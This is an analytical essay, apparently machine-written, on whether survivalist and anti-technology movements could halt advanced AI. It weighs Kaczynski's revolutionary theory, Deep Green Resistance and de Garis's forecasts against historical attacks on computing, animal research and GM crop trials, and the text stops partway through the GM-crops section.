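# Could survivalist or anti-technology movements halt advanced AI development?

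## The movements, and what it would mean to halt AI

Anti-technology movements are groups and currents of thought that oppose some or all of modern technology. Most of their members write, protest, vote or live with fewer machines. A few have attacked laboratories, power lines and researchers, and in the mid-2020s some attackers began to give artificial intelligence (AI) as their reason. Survivalists, who prepare to live through a collapse of society, share some of these fears but mostly have different goals. Whether any of these people could halt advanced AI depends on their goals and on what "halt" means, which could range from closing one laboratory to ending the technology.

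### Luddites and neo-Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines from 1811 onwards to defend their trades. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they first sought negotiation, regulation and protection, and some turned to breaking machines only after those efforts had repeatedly failed. This is usually called "collective bargaining by riot", which implies that an employer could, at least in principle, have ended the machine-breaking by offering better terms. No employer could offer terms that would satisfy someone who wants industry itself to disappear.

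Neo-Luddism is a broad modern distrust of technology that borrows the Luddites' name. Neo-Luddites generally object to far more technology than the Luddites did, but they are much less likely to destroy it. The American writer Chellis Glendinning tried to give the movement a programme in 1990 with a manifesto that called for dismantling nuclear technology and genetic engineering, among other things. A "Second Luddite Congress" met in a Quaker meeting hall in Ohio in 1996, and its manifesto rejected violence. The label now covers Amish farmers, environmentalists, academics and parents who want smartphones kept away from children.

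### Anti-technology extremism

Anti-technology extremism is the belief that modern technology is one harmful system that people must destroy, by violence if necessary. In *Stop the Machines*, the terrorism researcher Mauro Lubrano (2025) treats it as a set of ideas shared by several camps that are otherwise hostile to each other, not as a single movement. He finds it in three milieus.

Insurrectionary anarchists believe that a "techno-elite" is using technology to build a "prison-society". They attack infrastructure, research centres and technology companies, and with some exceptions they avoid killing. Eco-extremists believe that nature and technology are at war and take nature's side, against humanity if necessary. They advocate indiscriminate violence, and their targets have included universities, banks and shopping malls. Eco-fascists believe that technology cuts the bond between a people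 and its land, and they combine this belief with white supremacy. They mainly attack non-white people and those they call race traitors, but they also attack infrastructure.

The three movements pose rather different threats to AI. The anarchists choose targets connected to making technology. For the eco-fascists, technology is one grievance within a racial ideology, and much of their violence would not affect AI companies even if it achieved what they wanted. The eco-extremists, by Lubrano's account, think industrial civilisation will destroy itself and see themselves as helping it along, but they do not expect to win.

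Lubrano argues that the milieus nonetheless share four beliefs. They see technology as a "megamachine", a single system that has absorbed society, so reforming parts of it is pointless. They believe nature and humanity, however each camp defines them, need defending against it. They expect a catastrophe to sweep away the present order soon. And they favour leaderless, accelerationist struggle, in which individuals or small cells act without central command and use violence to hasten the collapse. Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995, has influenced all three camps. Leaderlessness makes these movements hard for the police to break up, but it presumably also makes a long, coordinated campaign hard to organise, which is a serious handicap against a worldwide industry.

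Alongside the milieus Lubrano sets three kinds of grievance, which are much more widespread than the extremism:

- A material grievance concerns livelihood. A machine takes a job or drives down a wage.
- An ontological grievance concerns what it is to be a person. Technology seems to wear away people's ties to one another and to nature, or their sense of running their own lives.
- An existential grievance concerns survival, with technology as a long-term danger to humanity.

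He places the violent strain chiefly in the existential category, among people who have given up on regulation. He still calls anti-technology extremism a fringe movement that is unlikely to threaten the existence of society, and he warns against over-securitising it. Securitisation means treating a public question as a security threat, which moves it from open debate to the police and intelligence services. He worries that heavy-handed treatment would confirm what extremists already say about surveillance and control.

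This scheme can miss people with grievances against AI. A warehouse worker who loses a job to a robot, a family living beside a new data centre and a programmer who expects AI to kill everyone all have grievances that fit Lubrano's list, but none of them need be an anarchist, an eco-extremist or a fascist. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) largely accepts this. He takes the attacks of April 2026 on the homes of OpenAI's chief executive and an Indianapolis city councillor as signs that such violence can come from individuals with no ties to a particular ideology or network. That reading depends on the attackers' motives, which the courts may still have to settle. He also cites research on an "accountability gap". When an automated system refuses a benefit or removes a job, it is hard to say who made the decision, so people direct their anger at visible targets, such as an executive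 or a building.

The objection seems right about who might become violent. It is much less useful for estimating how many will, because hundreds of millions of people have these worries and very few have attacked anybody. The people it describes also may not fit the definition, since someone who fears only AI may be content with cars, vaccines and power stations, and so not believe that technology is one harmful system. Such a person could want to end frontier AI but keep the rest of industrial society. That aim is narrower than that of any of the three milieus, and many lawful campaigners share it.

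### Survivalists

Survivalism is the practice of preparing to live through a collapse of society, usually by storing supplies and sometimes by withdrawing to a remote place. Many survivalists prefer to be called "preppers". *Survivalists and Preppers* (Crockford, 2021) traces the practice to the nuclear fears that followed the Second World War, though the word "survivalism" dates from the mid-1970s. It has right-wing, left-wing, religious and secular forms, and hardly any formal organisations. *Prepping as Implicit Activism* (Du Plessis and Husted, 2024) cites expert estimates of more than 20 million preppers worldwide, about half of them American, but these figures are rough because there are no membership lists and preppers tend to be secretive.

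Du Plessis and Husted also explain how prepping differs from activism, using a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. He called possible harm a *risk* when people attribute it to a decision and a *danger* when they attribute it to outside events. Activists treat the future as a matter of risk, since they think collective choices can improve it and accept some responsibility for the result. Preppers treat it as a danger, taking the disaster more or less as given and working on their own chances. Du Plessis and Husted based this on ten popular self-help books, so it is better evidence of what preppers read than of what they do. Prepping may also be indirectly political, as they argue, because it spreads the idea that life after capitalism is possible, but spreading that idea does not stop anyone from training an AI model.

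*Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* (Lotz, 2026) reported a surge of interest in prepping in the United States in late 2026, driven partly by fear of AI-led cyberattacks. The founder of one survival retailer told Lotz that sales between 27 October and 16 November had risen 450% compared with prior weeks. Customers were buying canned meat, radios and water filters. Some of the people building AI are also preparing. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Dupré) reports that technology billionaires are still getting ready for a collapse, and that AI seems to have made some of them more anxious about it. Evidently people can expect a catastrophe from a technology, or at least plan for one, and continue to develop it.

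Some survivalists have been violent. In 1983 and 1984 an American group called the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord set up a survivalist commune and tried to start a race war, until an FBI raid ended it. Crockford cites the historian Eckard Toy, who regards survivalists and right-wing extremists as separate subcultures that share some features, including paramilitary training and a belief that modern society is doomed. She also cites the sociologist Richard Mitchell, who holds that the great majority of survivalists are law-abiding. Their talk of weapons mostly concerns what they would do after society collapsed. Survivalists wait for the collapse rather than trying to cause it, as accelerationists do, and in the meantime they usually need jobs and working shops to build up their supplies. Survivalism alone is therefore unlikely to halt AI, and it matters here only where it overlaps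 with movements that carry out attacks.

### Campaigners for a pause

Groups such as Pause AI and Stop AI want governments or companies to suspend or end the development of the most powerful systems. The Lowy Institute describes them as expressions of genuine public concern and distinguishes them from extremism. It does the same for Anti-Tech Revolution, formerly Anti-Tech Resistance, which wants to dismantle the whole technological system by legal and non-violent means. A single scale from moderate to extreme works badly for these movements because sweeping goals don't always go with violent methods. Anti-Tech Revolution's goal is as sweeping as Kaczynski's was, but it uses the methods of an ordinary campaign, while a violent attacker may want only stricter rules for one industry.

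Lubrano draws the same line between ends and means. He distinguishes critics who use democratic channels, radicals who reject modern technology without violence, and extremists who use violence. He argues that lumping them together would be counterproductive and could push more people towards extremism. Doing so would also obscure which tactics work, because it would credit arsonists with laws that peaceful campaigns won.

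### How companies make frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day and the work of building them. A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To train one, a company runs enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips, which adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts the data well. The company then trains it further on particular tasks. The processing power this takes is called compute. It comes from large data centres, each of which holds many thousands of chips and uses as much electricity as a town or more. Only a few companies can afford to work at the frontier, but they are in more than one country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, several Chinese companies follow them, and Mistral builds large models in France. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access. Others publish them,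 and anyone with suitable hardware can then download, copy and modify the file. The developer cannot recall those copies. Much of the method is also published in research papers or known to people who move between employers.

### Local stop, delay and halt

People who say that an attack or a campaign "stopped" a technology can mean any of three things.

A **local stop** ends one project, laboratory or site while development of the technology continues elsewhere. For example, a university might cancel a planned AI laboratory after an arson attack, and the researchers it meant to hire might go to another university.

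A **delay** means the technology reaches a given level later than it otherwise would have. For example, if threats and damage forced every leading company to build more slowly, a model that would have appeared in 2031 might appear in 2032.

A **halt** means that development stops everywhere and does not resume. For example, development would have halted if every country with data centres banned the training of new models and nobody had started again thirty years later.

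In the middle case, the delay is the time between when a capability would have arrived and when it actually arrives. A local stop can cause no delay, as in the university example if the second laboratory does the same work just as fast. Competition also shortens the delay. If sabotage sets the leading company back six months and its nearest rival, unharmed, was two months behind, the sabotage delays the company by six months but the technology by only two, because the rival gets there first. A halt is a delay with no end, and it would still leave existing models in use, including every published copy.

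The three outcomes also differ in how easy they are to observe. A building's cancellation can be observed directly. A delay can only be estimated, since nobody knows when the technology would otherwise have arrived. A halt is never quite certain, because someone may later resume development.

### What the evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all this. The movements' writings show what attackers intend and how they expect to succeed, but not whether they are right. Case histories of earlier technologies come closest to showing cause and effect, because a historian can sometimes establish that a laboratory closed and why. But cost, regulation and public opinion were usually pushing in the same direction as the violence, and the cases people remember are not a representative sample.

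Statistical studies of political violence avoid relying on a few memorable cases by comparing many campaigns at once. But most of those campaigns sought a change of government or policy, and applying the findings to a technology that private companies are developing in several countries requires a further argument. Experiments can isolate the effect of violence on public opinion, but typically over a short period and among people with nothing at stake.

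Attacks on AI itself are the most relevant evidence but also the most limited. The record is short, and for many incidents it consists of criminal charges that no court has yet decided. Industry data can indicate how much a group would have to stop, but not how companies and governments would respond to the attempt. The results of lawful opposition provide a comparison because they show what people with wide support and access to courts and councils have achieved without violence.

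Counting is also difficult because, Lubrano warns, no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism exists. Existing databases miss some incidents and classify others as "left-wing", "anarchist", "radical environmentalist" or "right-wing", and he wants researchers to recode them. Europol, the European police agency, for example, attributes 36% of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025 to left-wing and anarchist groups, compared with 26% in 2024 and 46% in 2023, including foiled and failed attacks. Readers cannot tell from those percentages how many of the attackers were targeting technology. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, reviews the violence against AI so far, but that is only a recent part of anti-technology terrorism, which goes back decades.

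The gap matters most for claims about how often attacks succeed. To say that one attack in fifty closed a laboratory, a researcher would need a list of all fifty, including the small fires and failed devices that were reported only once, in a local newspaper. Without such a list, successful attacks are likely to be over-represented among those studied.

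## What the movements say would stop technology

People who want to bring down modern technology usually expect to do it through a general breakdown rather than one laboratory at a time. In the theories they follow, a small group either triggers that breakdown or takes advantage of one that was coming anyway. Some of the premises are sound, and the theorists are sometimes surprisingly frank about what success would require.

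### Kaczynski's argument

The most influential theory is Theodore Kaczynski's. The Washington Post (1995) printed his essay *Industrial Society and Its Future* after he threatened further killings if newspapers refused it. He developed the strategy in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), a book he wrote in prison. Together the two works make roughly this argument:

1. Modern technology is a single system, so a society that keeps some of it ends up keeping most of it.
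2. Reform cannot contain the system, because people come to depend on each new device and every legal barrier eventually gives way.
3. Any group that limits its own use of technology loses out to groups that do not.
4. Sooner or later the system will pass through a severe crisis.
5. In that crisis a small, committed movement can destroy it, much as minorities drove the French and Russian revolutions.
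6. Industrial society, once thoroughly broken, would take centuries to rebuild.

Kaczynski argues hardest against reform. Cars began as an option, he writes, but cities then changed until most people needed one. Each invention is attractive when considered alone, and nobody chooses their combined effect. He compares freedom to a weak landowner whose stronger neighbour repeatedly demands land and settles for half of what he asked, until the neighbour owns all of it. He also argues that scientists work for rewards, whereas people who resist a technology are only trying to avoid a loss, so they relax after a victory while research continues. He thinks a revolution would inspire more devotion than a campaign against a single technology such as genetic engineering, because it promises a whole new world.

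Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, examined the journals and letters in Kaczynski's archives and found that almost none of his ideas came from environmentalist sources, though many commentators have called him an environmentalist. Kaczynski's main complaint was psychological. He believed that people need to struggle for the necessities of life and that industry leaves them with substitutes such as hobbies and research. Clean power might satisfy an environmentalist, but presumably not Kaczynski, because clean machines remove just as much of that struggle as dirty ones.

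### One system, beyond reform

Kaczynski's argument that technology is one system requires AI and other technologies to depend on each other. Training a frontier model takes chips, power stations and a great deal of other industry, so anyone who wants to keep AI must keep most of the rest. But tractors, vaccines and power stations existed before large AI models and could presumably go on without them. If so, a society could give up AI and keep the others, which is what many opponents of AI want. Kaczynski's best reply is that dependence grows, and a country that has relied on AI for its software, accounts and medicine for twenty years may find it about as hard to give up as electricity.

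*A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) notes that even the extremists regard some technologies as more harmful than others, and that the one they see as central to the system changes as technology develops. AI is now becoming that central technology. A movement that hopes to destroy the system by attacking its central technology could therefore spend ten years trying and then find that the system depended on something else.

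Kaczynski also holds reform to a stricter standard than his own plan. He argues that no law can protect people permanently, because all social arrangements eventually break down and the technology will still be there. Yet when he considers whether industry might return after his revolution, he says there is no use worrying about events 500 or 1,000 years away. By his standard for reform, a treaty that held back a dangerous technology for 500 years would still be a failure.

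Kaczynski is more convincing about competition. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, rejects Kaczynski's conclusions but agrees that technological progress is an arms race, in which people have reasons to adopt a technology before anyone can regulate it properly. Moen points out that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who favours using technology to enhance human beings, has much the same worry about AI. Bostrom recommends research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), stronger institutions and more international cooperation. So someone can accept much of Kaczynski's diagnosis and still want stronger governments, which he would have opposed.

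### Everywhere, and for centuries

If restraint puts a country at a disadvantage, collapse puts it at a greater one. Kaczynski accepted this and wrote that the revolution had to be worldwide. He conceded that a partial success might leave dictators in control of the industrial system, but he thought the risk worth taking, partly because he expected dictatorships to run industry badly and break down sooner. China's record counts against that expectation. He listed it as a dictatorship in 1995, and its companies now rank just behind the American leaders in AI.

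His solution was for revolutionaries to consider supporting free trade, because a closely connected world economy would spread a breakdown in one major country to all the others. By 2016, Moen reports, he expected that a halt in the United States would cause a worldwide economic crisis and give revolutionaries elsewhere an opportunity. Economic crises do spread through trade, but a crisis is much less severe than a collapse, and countries that had lost a supplier would have strong reasons to replace it. An American collapse would probably delay AI for a long time, but developers in China and France would still have their staff, their data centres and every published model.

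Kaczynski argues that industry would take centuries to rebuild once it had been gone for a generation or so. He distinguishes technology that a village can maintain from technology that depends on large organisations. When the western Roman Empire fell, smiths went on making steel and craftsmen went on building water wheels, but the aqueducts decayed and people forgot how to build Roman roads. Most modern technology is of the second kind. A few craftsmen could not make a refrigerator without factory-made parts, and they would have no electricity to run one.

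Kaczynski is right that technology can regress, and frontier AI would be among the last technologies to return because it needs an exceptionally long chain of tools to make tools. A second industrial revolution would also lack much of the easily reached coal and ore that supplied the first. But Rome is a doubtful precedent for what he wanted, because its fall was regional. By Kaczynski's own account, four civilisations were about equally advanced by the late Middle Ages, and Europe, where the aqueducts had decayed, was the one that industrialised. After a modern collapse, people would also know what they had lost. Kaczynski answers that enthusiasm for progress is peculiar to modern society and that survivors might have no interest in rebuilding. That may be true of progress as an ideal, but parents would still want antibiotics for their children.

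Someone would therefore have to prevent repairs in every country for at least a generation. Moen thinks the revolutionaries would have to burn every advanced library, destroy the computers that hold scientific articles, and imprison, brainwash or execute everyone with an advanced scientific education. Kaczynski warns revolutionaries against pursuing social justice because they would have to enforce it. Enforcement needs central organisation, fast transport and long-distance communication, so they would have to keep most of the technological system. A permanent ban on rebuilding would surely need enforcing too, so his warning is also an unintended objection to such a ban.

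Even if everything in Kaczynski's theory worked, it would delay technology by several centuries rather than halt it, and it would kill most of the people it was supposed to free. The political scientist Michael Weinstein, who took Kaczynski's essay seriously as social criticism, remarked that most people alive could not survive for long in the kind of society Kaczynski wanted to restore.

### A small group's chance in a crisis

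The idea that a crisis could give a small group its chance deserves more serious consideration than the rest of the plan. Such a group does not need majority support or advance knowledge of when the crisis will come. It only has to be organised and sure of its purpose when the government is paralysed and other people are frightened and divided. It does not have to govern well afterwards either, because wrecking a system takes less skill than running one. Kaczynski adds that destruction is a simple goal whose success is easy to judge, whereas the socialist revolutionaries had a complicated goal and later governments could undo their work.

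Small, disciplined parties have taken power in crises, and Kaczynski cites Russia and Cuba. But those parties wanted to own the factories and railways and keep them running, and they promised their followers a better life. An anti-technology movement would offer less food and no electricity to people who were already short of both. Kaczynski saw part of this difficulty. He predicted that voters would throw out a green party that shrank the economy, and he advised revolutionaries to stay out of office until people blamed the industrial system itself for their hardships. But people can blame the electricity company for a blackout and still want the power restored. In a general breakdown, soldiers, engineers, neighbours and nearly everyone else outside the group would be trying to restore what it wanted to destroy.

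The plan also fits badly with Kaczynski's view that no society can predict its own behaviour for long, because the plan depends on a chain of predictions about how the whole world would behave. Moen suspects that Kaczynski did not need to believe it would work. Kaczynski treats disease in pre-industrial life as something people can bear stoically, because nobody imposed it on them, and he gives the benefits of technology almost no weight. On those values, any world without industry is better than any world with it, and even a hopeless attempt is worth making. Fleming quotes a 1971 journal entry that supports this suspicion, in which Kaczynski wrote that his motive was revenge and added, "I do not expect to accomplish anything by it." He wrote this seven years before his first bomb, so it cannot settle what he believed in 1995, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that an attacker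 with a strategy expects it to succeed.

Kaczynski insisted that followers should have no goal except ending technology, but some of the killers who borrowed from him had different goals. *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), records that Anders Breivik plagiarised Kaczynski's essay in 2011, and that the far-right attacker in Buffalo, New York, later copied its passages against leftists.

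A narrower version of the crisis argument seems more plausible for AI. If an AI system caused a disaster, the public might demand a ban, and a small organisation with a well-prepared proposal could greatly influence how governments responded. This would not require a wider collapse. But governments would have to impose the ban and keep working well enough to enforce it.

### Deep Green Resistance and the spreading collapse

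Kaczynski's movement waits for a crisis, whereas Deep Green Resistance argues that an underground could cause one. This American group began in 2011 with a book of the same name by Derrick Jensen, Lierre Keith and Aric McBay. It holds that industrial civilisation is destroying the planet, that no mass movement capable of stopping this will form, and that industrial infrastructure is fragile. It concludes that limited sabotage could start failures that spread until the whole system collapsed. LeVasseur (2017), in *Decisive Ecological Warfare*, finds apocalyptic and millennial themes in this argument, meaning the expectation of a catastrophe followed by a better world.

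Members of the group do not carry out the sabotage they recommend, so they have not tested their own theory. A member of its steering committee said in an interview that they did not belong to an underground and never wanted to, and by 2019 the group required members to pledge nonviolence. Fleming mentions it among the few radical environmentalist groups that have argued for lethal violence, and says none of them seem to have acted on this.

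A fault in one part of an electricity network can spread and black out a region, but repair crews usually restore the power. To cause a collapse, saboteurs would have to do damage faster than it could be repaired, for months or years and in many countries, while the police searched for them. That goes beyond limited sabotage and would need far more people than a small underground has. McBay himself cites a military strategist who found that violence short of total devastation may strengthen a people's determination. If so, attacks on the scale a small group could manage might well make the public more willing to defend and rebuild the system.

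Other radicals have been among the group's harshest critics. Michelle Renée Matisons and Alexander Reid Ross reviewed the book for the Institute for Anarchist Studies. They support armed struggle in some circumstances, but they object that the book accepts a partial "die-off" of humanity as a consequence of rapid collapse, and they expect poor people and people of colour to suffer first. They also object that a few self-appointed militants would decide everyone else's fate, through the kind of paramilitary hierarchy that the group otherwise blames on civilisation.

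The reviewers also doubt that the strategy would work. They cite Libya, where they say exploitation of the environment continued amid assassinations and bombings. Theories of collapse tend to overlook that industry can survive the end of public order and may fall under the control of whoever has the most guns. The reviewers also find the strategy contradictory, because the book rules out a mass movement and then calls for mass civil disobedience to support the underground.

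The leaders' hostility to transgender people drove away more potential allies. McBay left over the issue in 2012, and the *Earth First! Journal*, a leading radical environmentalist publication, stopped printing the group's material in 2013. Andreas Malm, a writer who defends some sabotage of infrastructure, has said the group's proposals would be disastrous for the vast majority of people. An underground depends on sympathisers for recruits, money and silence, and people like these might have been among them.

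This disagreement predates the group. In *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, Fulano (1996) criticised Kaczynski from within the anti-industrial movement and argued that people should withdraw carefully from the industrial system they had helped to build. Kaczynski had warned that people would one day depend on machines so completely that turning them off would amount to suicide. Fulano replied that people already depended on them that much. If that was true in 1996, a sudden collapse was already the most dangerous way to leave that system.

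### Anti-Tech Resistance

Anti-Tech Resistance, founded in France in 2022, adopts most of Kaczynski's theory. It holds that technology is one system, that reform is impossible, and that a revolution should cause failures that spread through all of industry. But it works in the open, and its known methods are talks, workshops, protests and blockades.

In November 2024 the group blockaded a cybersecurity event in Rennes because the event supported military and civilian AI. In February 2025 it held a counter-summit against the AI Action Summit in Paris. It also disrupted a rival counter-summit that had invited the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, whom it accused of being pro-AI. Hidalgo cancelled her talk, so the disruption had an effect, but on an event for critics of AI. The group follows Kaczynski's rule about a single goal and declines to place itself on the left or the right. In response,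 French left-wing, environmental and anti-fascist groups have called it reactionary. Its lawful methods can win people over to the theory but cannot bring about the collapse that the theory calls for, so the group has to wait for one.

### De Garis's war over superhuman machines

Hugo de Garis's 2005 book *The Artilect War* forecasts a conflict between two halves of humanity. De Garis worked in AI himself, and when he summarised the book in 2008, he was directing a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China. He had been writing on the subject since 1989, and in an early article, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he already expected it to become the main issue in world politics.

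De Garis expects humanity to divide over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human being. Cosmists want to build them, almost as a religion. Terrans want to prevent it, because artilects might exterminate humanity. Cyborgs want to become artilects, and the Terrans count them as enemies too. In his scenario, political parties form around these positions as robots grow cleverer, and the argument becomes bitter. Assassins kill the heads of companies and saboteurs burn robot factories. The Terrans realise that they must act before artilects exist, because they could not defeat them afterwards. They seize the world government that de Garis thinks likely by the middle of the century and begin killing their opponents. But the Cosmists have foreseen this and armed themselves, and billions of people die.

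The numbers behind the forecast are weak. De Garis estimates artilect intelligence by comparing how fast hardware could switch bits with how fast a brain might, which does not measure intelligence. He gets the death toll by extending the trend in deaths from the Napoleonic Wars through the two world wars. His evidence that humanity would split evenly comes from votes at his own talks, where between 40% and 60% of the audience usually favoured building artilects. They were voting on what humanity should do, and he admits that most of them were highly ambivalent, so the votes are weak evidence that people would kill each other over the question.

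His reasoning about timing is better. If people believe that a technology will become unstoppable after a certain point, they have a reason to act before then, and its builders have a reason to prepare for that. The April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive resembles an early step in his sequence, but one resemblance is weak evidence that the remaining steps will follow.

De Garis takes violent opposition to AI more seriously than almost any other forecaster, but in his account saboteurs have no prospect of stopping it by themselves. Their assassinations and arson strengthen the builders' resolve. He also expects the AI industry to become too large to stop easily, and the American and Chinese militaries to keep building because neither can let the other get ahead. The Terrans have a serious chance only when they take over a world government, and even then de Garis does not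 say who wins.

### Survivalists, militias and research

Survivalists have no comparable theory of how to stop technology, because most of them are preparing to outlast a collapse, not cause one. Their preparations would even hinder Kaczynski's plan. He counted on surviving technical books being few and scattered, but millions of households with tools, radios and water filters would presumably make recovery a little faster.

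Survivalism has a documented overlap with armed movements. The Institute for Anarchist Studies review names Elohim City and the Covenant as survivalist compounds with ties to militias, both built around violent white supremacism. The Covenant, whose attempt to start a race war ended with an FBI raid, comes closest to the accelerationist pattern. Its enemies were racial and political, and ending a line of scientific research would not have advanced its goals.

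It is harder to establish whether any survivalist group has ever tried to stop a research programme, because the records of anti-technology attacks have gaps. Existing databases might list a survivalist who attacked a laboratory as a right-wing extremist, without connecting the attack to survivalism or technology.

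## Attacks on scientists and laboratories

Survivalists had no part in the best-documented attacks on research. The attackers opposed the Vietnam War, computerised surveillance, animal experiments, genetically modified crops or nanotechnology. Most wanted to end one line of work, which should be easier than ending industry. Some closed a site or drove a scientist out of a field, but none halted a technology, and there is little clear evidence that they delayed one.

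### Computing

In August 1970 four opponents of the Vietnam War bombed the University of Wisconsin building that housed the Army Mathematics Research Center, which worked under contract to the US Army. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had no connection to the centre, and injured three other people. It wrecked much of the physics department, which shared the building, and disrupted experiments, some of which had taken years. The centre suffered comparatively little damage, and it moved and kept working for the army. Three of the bombers went to prison in the 1970s, and the fourth is still missing. People who were in Madison then often describe the bombing as the end of the local anti-war movement, although protest was declining on other American campuses too.

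The French group CLODO was much more careful, and killed or seriously injured nobody. Its name stood for a committee to "liquidate or subvert" computers, and it carried out about ten attacks, mostly around Toulouse, in 1980 and 1983. The members described themselves as data-processing workers who objected to the use of computers for surveillance and control. They attacked computer manufacturers, an insurance office and a government computer centre. A fire at one manufacturer in May 1980 caused about a million francs of damage, and the attack on the government centre in January 1983 caused about 30 million. The police raided a radio station and arrested five people, but found no credible link to the group, and nobody has ever identified a member.

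CLODO's attacks caused heavy damage, killed no one and led to no convictions, but they made no visible difference to French computing. In 1982 the state telephone company began installing terminals for Minitel, an early public online service, across the country, and several million homes and offices had one by the end of the decade. CLODO claimed in 1983 that its damage had caused "substantial delays", which may well be true of the offices it hit. But it also called its attacks mainly propaganda and said it did not believe society could go back to a time before computers. The group stopped after December 1983, apparently by choice. Its most noticeable effect was that European firms and governments paid more attention to protecting their computers.

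Kaczynski's campaign lasted much longer. He planted or posted 16 bombs over 17 years, killing three people and, by Lubrano's count, injuring 23 others. The dead were a computer shop owner, a man who worked in advertising, and a timber industry lobbyist, none of them researchers. The injured included several academics. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, and Charles Epstein, a geneticist in San Francisco, suffered permanent injuries in the same week of 1993, but both returned to work. A bomb at Berkeley in 1985 ended a graduate student's hopes of becoming an astronaut, and he became a professor of engineering instead.

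The FBI eventually had more than 150 people working on the case. Kaczynski's one clear success was getting his essay published in 1995, but his brother recognised the ideas in it, which led to his arrest the following April. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023. During the 17 years of his campaign, the computer network that grew into the internet went from roughly a hundred machines to several million. Less than one bomb a year, against victims chosen from half a dozen industries, could hardly have affected that growth, and Kaczynski's own theory gave him no reason to think it would.

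### Animal research

Opponents of animal experiments came closer to stopping their targets. Huntingdon Life Sciences was a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other firms. In 1997 a television programme showed its staff mistreating dogs, and in 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close the company. Many supporters only wrote letters and demonstrated. Others threatened employees and damaged property, and extended the campaign to people who worked for the company's customers, suppliers, shareholders and banks. In February 2001 masked men beat the company's managing director.

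For several years the company was in danger. Its bank withdrew, its shares fell to a few pence, brokers stopped trading them, and it moved its stock-market listing to the United States. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed the listing of its parent company on the day it was due. But Huntingdon usually found another partner when one left. When no private firm would take the risk, the British government provided an account at the Bank of England and arranged insurance through the trade department. A New York exchange listed the shares in late 2006.

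In 2005 the UK Parliament made it a specific offence to interfere with an animal research organisation's contracts, and in 2006 the US Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. An American jury convicted six SHAC campaigners in 2006. In January 2009 an English court sentenced seven leading British members to up to 11 years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail. SHAC closed in 2014 after 15 years, but the laboratories it had tried to shut carried on testing and later changed owners.

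Cambridge University's proposed centre for brain research on primates is the best-known project in this field to be stopped by local opposition, but violence was only part of the reason. The local council refused planning permission, partly because the police expected protests at the site to endanger the public. Campaigners argued against the centre at a public inquiry in 2002, and the planning inspector agreed with them. The deputy prime minister overruled the inspector in November 2003, citing the national interest. Two months later the university dropped the project anyway because its estimated cost had risen to more than £30 million, partly because of security. Lawful objections had delayed the project while costs rose, and the prospect of attacks made the building more expensive. It is hard to say whether either alone would have been enough to stop the project.

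Oxford University was also building an animal laboratory at the time. The main contractor pulled out in July 2004, after activists threatened its parent company's shareholders, and the site stood idle for about 16 months. Oxford then obtained court orders restricting protest, hired a contractor whose name it kept secret, and opened the building in 2008. In 2006 several hundred people marched through the city in support of animal research, which almost nobody in Britain had done before. Because Oxford had already begun construction, giving up would have cost it far more than it cost Cambridge.

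Individual scientists were easier to stop. Dario Ringach, who studied vision in monkeys at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave up primate research in 2006. Activists had been harassing him and his family at home, and had recently left an incendiary device meant for one of his colleagues. He wrote to them that they had won and asked them to leave his family alone. He stayed at the university and took up other research. David Jentsch, also at the university, continued his experiments after activists burned his car in 2009, and organised a rally in favour of animal research.

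Nikos Logothetis ran one of Europe's leading primate laboratories at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, Germany. An activist filmed secretly in his laboratory, and insults and threats followed. In 2015 he announced that he would stop working with monkeys, and in 2020 that he was moving to Shanghai to help lead a new centre for primate research. The campaign ended his experiments in Tübingen, but China, where there were fewer objections to such work, gained an experienced scientist.

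Some suppliers also gave in to activists. A family in Staffordshire that bred guinea pigs for laboratories closed the business in 2005, after a six-year campaign in which activists stole a relative's remains from a churchyard. Four people went to prison over the campaign. British laboratories could still buy guinea pigs from other breeders.

The Home Office's annual count of scientific procedures on animals in Great Britain rose from about 2.7 million in 1999, the year SHAC began, to about 4.1 million in 2012. Most of that growth came from breeding genetically altered mice. By 2024 the total had fallen to about 2.6 million, but most of the fall came after 2015, when SHAC no longer existed and attacks were rare, so the timing does not support crediting the violence.

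These totals do not rule out a delay, since procedures might have risen faster without the campaign. They are also a poor measure of the experiments activists cared most about, because dogs, cats and primates make up a very small share of the count. British procedures on primates stayed in the low thousands while the use of mice rose sharply. Fear may have discouraged some primate work, but primates are also expensive, and the law already required scientists to use other species where they could. In the United States, where activists attacked researchers over the same period, the government's count of primates in research reached a record of nearly 76,000 in 2017.

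### Genetically modified crops

Saboteurs destroyed more experiments in crop science than in any other field. In 2012 Marcel Kuntz, a French plant biologist who supports genetically modified (GM) crops, published a count of about 80 attacks on GM crops belonging to universities and government institutes in Europe, mostly in France, Germany, Britain and Switzerland. He left out company trials, so the full number is larger. The attackers mostly harmed plants rather than people, and many acted openly, in daylight, expecting to argue their case in court. In 2000 a British jury acquitted 28 Greenpeace activists who had cut down a field of GM maize, so at least some of the public sympathised.

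A single attack could end a trial. One morning in August 2010, about 60 activists uprooted GM vines that a public institute in Colmar, eastern France, was testing for resistance to a virus. The attack destroyed years of work, even though the institute had involved local people, including critics of GM crops, in planning the experiment.

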